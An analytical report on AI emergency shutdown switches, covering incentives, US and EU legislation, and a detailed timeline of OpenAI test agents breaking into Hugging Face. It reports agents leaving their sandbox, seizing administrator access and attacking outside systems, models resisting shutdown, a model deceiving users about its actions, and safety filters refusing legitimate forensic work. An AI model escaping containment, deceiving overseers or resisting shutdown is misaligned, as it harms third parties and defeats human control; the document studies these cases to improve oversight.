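An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot goes further, arguing in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two 2026 incidents. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a badly configured test. In the other, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and researchers attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI agents. He is probably right about the first harmful act in each case, which a switch never prevents. But the 2,000 packages presumably did not arrive all at once, and a shutdown partway through would have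 reduced the number, provided that someone had noticed the uploads and known whose agents they were.

### A switch that attackers or accidents can trigger

Anyone who can stop a service in an emergency can also stop it maliciously. The Indian Express cites earlier worries that hackers could take over kill switches and back doors in smartphones and web infrastructure. Slashdot relays a similar warning about chips that a regulator could disable remotely by letting their licences expire. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner is titled *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

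An emergency switch is more dangerous the more systems it controls. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests designing every data-centre chip to stop unless it receives an approved message every minute. An attacker could then stop the chips by blocking the messages, without having to forge a stop order. Accidents could interrupt the messages too. If the service sending them hypothetically worked 99.99% of the time, it would still be down for about 53 minutes a year, and every chip that relied on it would stop at once.

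A developer's own switch adds less risk, because the developer's senior engineers can already take the service down. But a faster switch makes a stolen password more dangerous. The developer could let one person on duty suspend an account or a feature but require two people to withdraw a whole model, which would slow the largest shutdowns somewhat.

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders to delete another model. Shutdown controls should therefore be out of the model's reach.

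### Customers who cannot do without the model

O'Brien and colleagues expected customers' dependence on a model to become the main drawback of shutting it down. They thought a full shutdown was more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' software, which could lead to deaths in some industries. As more customers came to rely on a model, they and the company's shareholders would resist any restriction more strongly. Companies that issue web certificates have faced similar pressure and delayed revoking faulty ones.

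By 2026 emergency shutdowns had become a practical worry for businesses. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, told ITPro that an emergency switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on one model. Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to design their systems so that business processes can continue if a supplier is forced offline.

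Customers also have few ways to stop an agent themselves. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells to this market, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A business that can't stop its own agent needs the developer to have a working switch, even though it also fears that the developer will use it.

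Fallbacks, such as the older model that Notion used in June, reduce the conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers could keep access through an approved list, move to an earlier model or ordinary software, or hand the work back to people, and that contracts should require such plans. A substitute can still fail, for instance if its memory is too short for the prompts it receives. For some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it could be wiser to limit the use of AI than to rely on a fallback.

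### When halting pays

A small calculation shows why a developer may wait too long. Let $c$ be the cost of halting a model for an hour, $h$ the harm it does each hour if the fear about it is correct, and $p$ the probability that the fear is correct. Leaving the model on costs $p \times h$ per hour on average, while halting it costs $c$. Halting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{h}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that halting a model costs 5 million dollars ($c$) and would prevent 500 million dollars ($h$) in harm if the danger is real. Halting is then justified if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1%. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the harm and strangers bear the rest, the developer compares 5 million with 50 million and waits until the probability reaches 10%. Between 1% and 10%, halting is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

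Making the developer pay for all the harm closes that gap, but the developer can then halt too early if it ignores what an outage costs its customers. If customers lose another 20 million an hour, the total cost is 25 million and the right threshold for society is 5%. A developer that ignored those losses would still halt at 1%.

The time it takes to restore a model can matter even more. Suppose that any halt lasts 19 days, roughly as long as Fable was offline, and that without a halt somebody would end the harm by other means after 10 hours. With the original numbers, the halt costs 2.28 billion dollars and prevents at most 5 billion in harm, so the threshold rises from 1% to about 46%. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would never halt, even if it were certain of the danger. If a review could clear a false alarm within two hours, so that only a real danger kept the model offline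 for 19 days, the threshold would fall to about 0.4% for a developer that bore all the harm. Agreed conditions for restarting a model may therefore help make emergency stops practical as much as a faster switch would.

Estimating $h$ and $p$ is the hard part in practice. If two executives disagree only about whether the possible harm is 50 million or 5 billion an hour, their thresholds will be 10% and 0.1%. The formula also fits a continuing harm, such as a stream of fraudulent payments, much better than a single irreversible one.

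### Rivals that keep running

A company that halts its model can lose customers permanently. O'Brien and colleagues feared that a cautious company would lose users to a less careful competitor, at least until the competitor had a serious accident of its own. Competition could also push companies to play down risks before release, so that the emergency switch would be needed more often. Vermeer still saw the same problem in 2026, telling Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a switch even where building one is easy.

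OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence against this. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release while Anthropic had a strong model on the market, and thezvi argued that Anthropic was now freer to hold back a release in return.

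But GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, and its predecessor was still available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described the delay as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. The case shows that a company will delay a product while facing competition. Withdrawing one that thousands of businesses use is more expensive, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only because the government ordered it to.

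O'Brien and colleagues suggest two ways to change the incentives. Holding developers liable for failing to withdraw a dangerous model promptly would make them bear more of the harm. A mutual insurance fund, like the clubs through which shipowners share large losses, would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need to prevent free riding and avoid paying companies for releasing models they should have tested better.

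### Promises that lawyers would rather keep vague

The legal objection, raised by Lily Li, is that a company that breaks a promise can be sued for false advertising. If it promises to stop any model within ten minutes, for example, it risks a suit the first time a shutdown takes twelve.

This is one lawyer's explanation, and Google, Meta and OpenAI did not give it as a reason in the replies Inc. Russia reports. The risk is plausible, but careful wording can reduce it. A company could publish the results of its last drill, including the failures, without guaranteeing the next one. It could also describe ten minutes as a target and commit only to measuring and reporting the actual times. Either approach would reassure customers less than a guarantee but tell them more than publishing nothing.

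Staying silent is also becoming harder. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, though companies can still answer in general terms. A common standard would help because all competitors would have to make the same promise, so none would gain a marketing advantage from it, and each could point to a shared definition of "stopped" in court.

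Service contracts create another legal problem because they often guarantee customers a minimum uptime or fast repair after an outage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such terms could pressure a company to put a dangerous model back online, and recommend emergency exceptions. Tam, in *United States*, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties and to set up ways to suspend autonomous functions.

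### Smaller stops, agreed triggers and practice

Developers can avoid much of the cost of a shutdown by starting with a smaller measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suspending one feature costs 50,000 dollars an hour and prevents all the harm in the earlier example. Even a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm should then act once the probability of harm reaches 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues recommend scaling thresholds in this way, with a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown.

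The right shutdown measure depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an internet address or API access may be enough against a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed could require several broader measures at once. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that businesses prepare by listing all their agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each agent's workload its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without disturbing the others.

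Staff also need to know in advance when to act. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented incident. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the questions, and over the next hour the figure rises to 30%. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential users once customers mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that somebody is hacking the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and orders a full shutdown without waking them. The team later discovers that the model itself did the hacking to get more computing power.

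The example also shows that a trigger can easily fire late. People see only about one in ten of the faulty answers, because the rest go to software. If the 3% limit applies to all responses, customers can mark at most 1.5% of them as faulty in the first hour, and the limit is reached only when the fault rate hits 30%, around three o'clock. A rehearsal using automated customers could reveal this delay before a real incident.

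Legal triggers can be open to interpretation. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would allow a forced halt only when a risk is both foreseeable and close at hand, and could cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds define how large the harm must be but not how likely, so two officials could accept both figures and still disagree about whether a 2% chance is enough. The draft is also meant for extreme cases, so a developer would need much lower triggers for its own smaller stops.

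### Who is writing a standard

Several groups are now working on rules that could include emergency stops. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed a "Paris call" that commits them to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitment.

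Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint safety body, which is expected to start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it plans to support outside tests before release, set rules for incident reports, decide how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments and accredit auditors. Emergency shutdown is not on the list, though it could fall under the voluntary commitments. The same article says the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

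The White House has since obtained dates for AI oversight measures from six companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, says Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical monitoring by the end of December. The quoted passages give no maximum time for stopping a model.

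Developers also differ on what the control should do. According to Axios, OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown, while Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. A standard could accommodate both approaches by setting a required result, such as a maximum time from alert to confirmed stop, and letting each company decide how to achieve it.

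## Who can order a shutdown

An emergency shutdown needs a control that works and a person with the authority to use it. In June the American government had the authority to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, but Anthropic had no control that could bar only them. In other cases, an engineer who could stop a model in minutes may first have to find an executive who will allow it. Several laws and bills would solve only one of these two problems.

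### Inside the company

Developers' published safety frameworks mostly cover whether to release a model, which is a slower decision than whether to shut one down. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Staff can ask the panel to treat a fast-moving risk urgently, and its chair should then arrange an immediate response with the company's leaders. This process is adequate for a danger that builds over a day or two, but in the middle of the night it depends on senior people answering their phones.

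The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to an emergency procedure by committing the company to prepare for restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency, and to run exercises. It left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In its August 2025 framework, xAI committed to temporarily shutting a system down completely if letting it run would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but it did not name the person who would make that judgment.

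None of these three documents identifies a duty officer who can withdraw a public model alone at night, though unpublished procedures may well do so. The team leader in O'Brien and colleagues' invented incident had a written plan, but Guidelight found no formal public plan even at OpenAI. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives ordinary employees real authority, but only over research and testing, where a needless pause does much less harm than taking ChatGPT away from its users.

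### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. This limit mattered to companies that release open weights, which had feared they would have to recall copies held by other people. Cloud companies would have needed to be able to cut off customers who trained or ran such models on their machines.

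The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would use the switch. But state officials could not have ordered a shutdown directly and would have had to go to court.

*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill. Critics said it threatened innovation and that some of its requirements were technically infeasible. The second objection looks weak today for hosted models, since Anthropic has withdrawn two in an evening. Elon Musk supported the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom criticising the company's opposition. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

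California had no shutdown requirement for the next two years. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, covers the publication of incident procedures but doesn't require a shutdown switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would require a working kill switch and let an official order its use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

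The U.S. House of Representatives text that Lieu published, dated ten days earlier, applies only to companies that meet three conditions. The company must run an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at ordinary cloud prices, or run a product that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to others through an API or hosted service. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A large reseller might qualify as well as the developer. A new laboratory with a very capable model and few sales would not be covered, at least until the Department of Homeland Security made its required annual update to the definitions.

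Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model's output, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

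The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
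- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

These thresholds are uneven, because $90 million in damage is too little to meet the second, but a model that hides a trivial action from a monitor meets the third on a literal reading. The Secretary must also find that an incident has already occurred, so the bill gives no power to act on a warning alone. It probably would not have authorised the June order against Fable 5, which was based on a claimed weakness in the safeguards when no incident had been reported.

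The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (staged attacks on a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. Lieu argued in August that break-ins by rogue agents made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The best-known of these, the attack on Hugging Face, began as an internal OpenAI evaluation, so it's unclear whether the exclusion would apply. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define structured testing. The bill could resolve this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches somebody else's computers.

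After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It must do this "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours. The department then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or the company's data.

That check comes after a real emergency, and the bill requires no drill beforehand. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the developer fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer could apparently discover during an emergency that its switch was broken, fix it three weeks later and owe no penalty.

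Otherwise the fines are up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue. The companies with the most widely used models would therefore lose the smallest share of their revenue by delaying.

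### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch but leave its use to the developer. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

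Paul's concern is about drafting, and a threshold like the one in the House bill would address much of it. Kennedy's approach has a bigger weakness, because it would give companies a better switch but leave their incentive to wait too long before using it.

Neither bill has become law, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win supermajorities after the November elections, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. If they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. It would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a presidential veto.

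### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that revived the kill switch idea from the bill he had vetoed, but did not require a switch. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the order told state agencies to determine by 16 November whether one was feasible. The order also raised the possibility of having an independent organisation continuously verify that the switch works, according to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”*. That would address a weakness of H.R. 9917, under which the government checks the switch only after a shutdown order.

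Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that developers prepare verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A summary of the recommendations in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds several details:

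- Companies would work out the protocols with cloud providers and include ways to halt training and disable agents.
- Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.
- The developer would have to act first. The state would step in only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act.
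- A shutdown order would stay in force while courts heard an appeal.

Allowing the state to order a shutdown only after the company fails to act makes political abuse harder, but it adds a step, because officials must first decide whether the company has failed. The word "immediate" is too vague to settle that. Suppose a developer says it needs six more hours to investigate while an attack on a hospital continues. Unless the law sets a deadline, the state and the company will spend some of those hours arguing about whether the company has refused.

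The value of the tests depends on who conducts them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The recommendations are therefore that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, license auditors, and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. They also include extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help someone who has seen a shutdown test fail.

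These are proposals for legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has indicated that he will work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act deals with stopping in three separate places, and only one of them mentions a stop button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. If a bank's credit-scoring system were built on a language model, a bank employee could halt the system, but the model would keep serving everyone else. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, and the first will apply from December 2027.

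Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer could hardly reduce some of those risks without being able to withdraw the model, but the article doesn't explicitly require that ability or any test of whether a withdrawal works.

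Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. EU law defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, while recall includes disabling a product that customers already have. In an emergency the Commission would therefore probably need a recall. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the company, which suits a dispute about compliance better than an attack in progress. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

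The Commission can therefore order a recall even though developers have no explicit duty to keep a shutdown switch ready. Britain has no law specifically on the emergency shutdown of AI models, and the government rejected an amendment on the subject by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer.

| Instrument | Requires a working switch | Who can order its use | Time limit | Test of the switch | Status in late 2026 |
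|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes | No official directly | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed time | Only after an order | Not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | The developer | None in Kennedy's outline | None in Kennedy's outline | Blocked in September |
| California recommendations | Yes | The state, if the developer fails to act | "Immediate" | Periodic and independent | No bill passed |
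| EU Article 14 | Yes, in each high-risk system | The person overseeing the system | None | Part of the check before sale | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU Article 55 | Not explicitly | Nobody | None | None | In force |
| EU Article 93 | No | European Commission | None fixed | None | In force |

### False alarms

Supporters of the House bill say a shutdown switch makes fast development tolerable. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares it to the brakes that let people drive fast. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Nextgov that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch" (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

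Critics worry more about what triggers a shutdown order than about whether developers should be able to stop their models. Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, calls detection "the real bottleneck" and objects that the proposal doesn't say who decides, how quickly they must decide, or what happens if a mistaken order cuts off an essential service. He is wrong about who decides, because the House bill names the Secretary, but he is right about speed and mostly right about mistaken orders.

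Under the House bill, a company that believes an order is mistaken has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary, who issued the order, then has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. If the company uses the full 48 hours, its model could be offline for a week before it gets an answer. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting a model. Given how long Fable stayed offline, those omissions may matter more than the exact conditions for ordering a shutdown.

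### Political misuse

In June, the government used export-control law to force two models off the market. Fox News warns that the House bill could give Washington significant new power over the largest AI companies. That power would be harder to abuse than the one used in June, because the bill requires a finding that an incident occurred, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. But the bill wouldn't repeal the export-control power, so an official could still use it to avoid the new conditions.

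A government can also fail to act when it should. The Secretary of Homeland Security serves under the president, and Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in the week of Newsom's order. Giving states the power to order a shutdown would let a second authority act if the federal government refused, but it would also let more officials shut a model down for bad reasons. California's proposal, under which the state could act only after the developer failed to, seems a reasonable compromise if the law sets the developer a deadline.

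### Models on other people's servers

Marlin also points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach, so the House bill "controls providers, not crime". Lieu answers that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are already hacking other companies without authorisation. Both are right. A law limited to hosted models would still cover the systems behind the Hugging Face attack if it dealt properly with testing. The California recommendations acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

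Even a model running in the United States could be hard to stop if its operator refused. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Officials would also have to find the machines first, and on-site backup power might keep them running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

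## How long it took to tell the organisations affected

For a week in July 2026, nobody could have used any of these powers against OpenAI, because nobody knew that its AI agents were the ones that had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out on 13 July. On 20 July, three days after they first made contact about the break-in, the two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's.

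The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI uses to measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a model that only the company's researchers used. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part without its usual filters. No other case is as well documented from both the victim's side and the developer's.

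### From the first outside action to publication

The times below are in UTC. Most come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The times of the first and last actions that Hugging Face could recover come from its own reconstruction, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
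| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovers, on another company's servers |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their own commands there |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice and says it does not know which model was involved |
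| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and recognise a single incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes |

Some accounts date the attack from 9 July and others from 11 July. On 9 July the agents took over a program that someone else was running on rented servers, and they used it as a base. They got into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service, on 11 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for 57 hours and 36 minutes of that time.

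So 9 July is the better starting point for measuring how long OpenAI's agents were attacking outsiders before OpenAI knew, and 11 July for measuring how quickly Hugging Face noticed an intruder. The two companies still give different times for the agents' activity on the rented servers. Hugging Face records the agents running commands there with full control at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI lists the first command at 08:30. This difference doesn't affect any of the delays discussed here.

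Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings over the weekend of Saturday 11 July, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts alerts eventually connected them. It also reports that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, a fix that hints at what went wrong.

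Hugging Face staff then sent the attack logs to commercial AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. It was probably not much, since the company says the AI-assisted analysis took hours where such work usually takes days.

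### Two companies in contact about one incident

OpenAI's technical report dates its first enquiry to 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The report came three weeks after the talk and explicitly puts the notice and the enquiry on separate days, so 17 July is the safer date. That makes the wait from first contact to recognition three days, rather than the four implied by Willison's date.

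The enquiry didn't reveal where the intruder came from because OpenAI, writing as one of Hugging Face's many customers, asked whether the intruder had taken OpenAI's data. Hugging Face could answer that by checking which customer records the intruder had opened, without tracing where the intruder came from. OpenAI did not yet recognise any reason to ask about the intruder's origin.

Hugging Face's notice also gave readers little reason to suspect that an AI developer's own test was responsible. It described an autonomous system, apparently built on a tool for security research, working through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It suggested that the model was either a hosted one that somebody had jailbroken or an open-weight one without restrictions. Both guesses imply a human attacker who had chosen the target. A member of OpenAI's security team who read the notice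 would naturally have thought of customers misusing the company's models before thinking of their own colleagues.

The companies held matching evidence, though perhaps not yet on 17 July. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the address of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept stolen material. OpenAI's report doesn't say when, or whether Hugging Face's staff knew whose server it was. If they had both details by 17 July, one specific question from either company could have settled the matter that day.

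Stolen credentials eventually connected the two investigations. On 19 July OpenAI started investigating strange activity in its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. It also recognised the storage account and the server address. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

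A general description of an attack is a poor way to find the developer responsible, because thousands of organisations run AI agents in sandboxes. A server's address is more useful because the server has only one owner. Victims have reasons to withhold such details, especially when they have reported a crime, as Hugging Face had by 16 July. But they could share them privately with the security teams of the few companies that train the most capable models. Each company would only have to search its own records for an address or an account name.

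Hugging Face doesn't seem to have held the delay against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in investigating and repairing the damage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the break-in

OpenAI could have caught the problem without help from Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, and agents accessing the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* identifies both episodes as missed warnings.

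A more serious alert followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed the shared server. This time the responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the case. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

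Detection worked in these episodes, and the responders fixed the server quickly. But they treated the agents' behaviour as a software fault to be repaired, and the models went back to the same kind of test. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. Paging staff quickly does little good if the person on call sees only a server flaw and nobody who would recognise the model as dangerous hears about it.

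OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It is writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause the work. It is also building a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This wouldn't help if someone responded but misjudged the situation, and on 27 June somebody did respond and decided to let the test continue.

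### The July delay in six stages

| Stage | What had to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face notices the intruder and cuts its access | At most 57 h 36 min from entry |
| Attribute | The companies trace the agents to OpenAI | About 7 days from the cutoff |
| Reach | OpenAI and Hugging Face exchange the news | Same day |
| Decide | OpenAI's responders choose to stop the tests | Up to 5 h 34 min from the alert on 19 July |
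| Execute | OpenAI ends active tests and blocks new ones | Complete by 20 July; exact time unknown |
| Clear up | OpenAI shuts down the last version in the research model's family | 9 days after recognition |

The stages happened in a different order. Hugging Face ended the attack a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI began stopping the tests a day before it connected them with Hugging Face. Identifying the agents took 11 days from their first outside action, 7 from the end of the attack and 3 from OpenAI's enquiry.

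Going by the dates, the clear-up took longest, but most of the urgent work was finished early. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and inference for the model and others derived from it on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked.

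The delay in attribution did the most damage. Hugging Face was safe after 13 July, but ExploitGym was still running at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents based on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared server. If OpenAI had known on 13 July what its agents had done, it could have stopped the tests and removed that material before the later agents used it.

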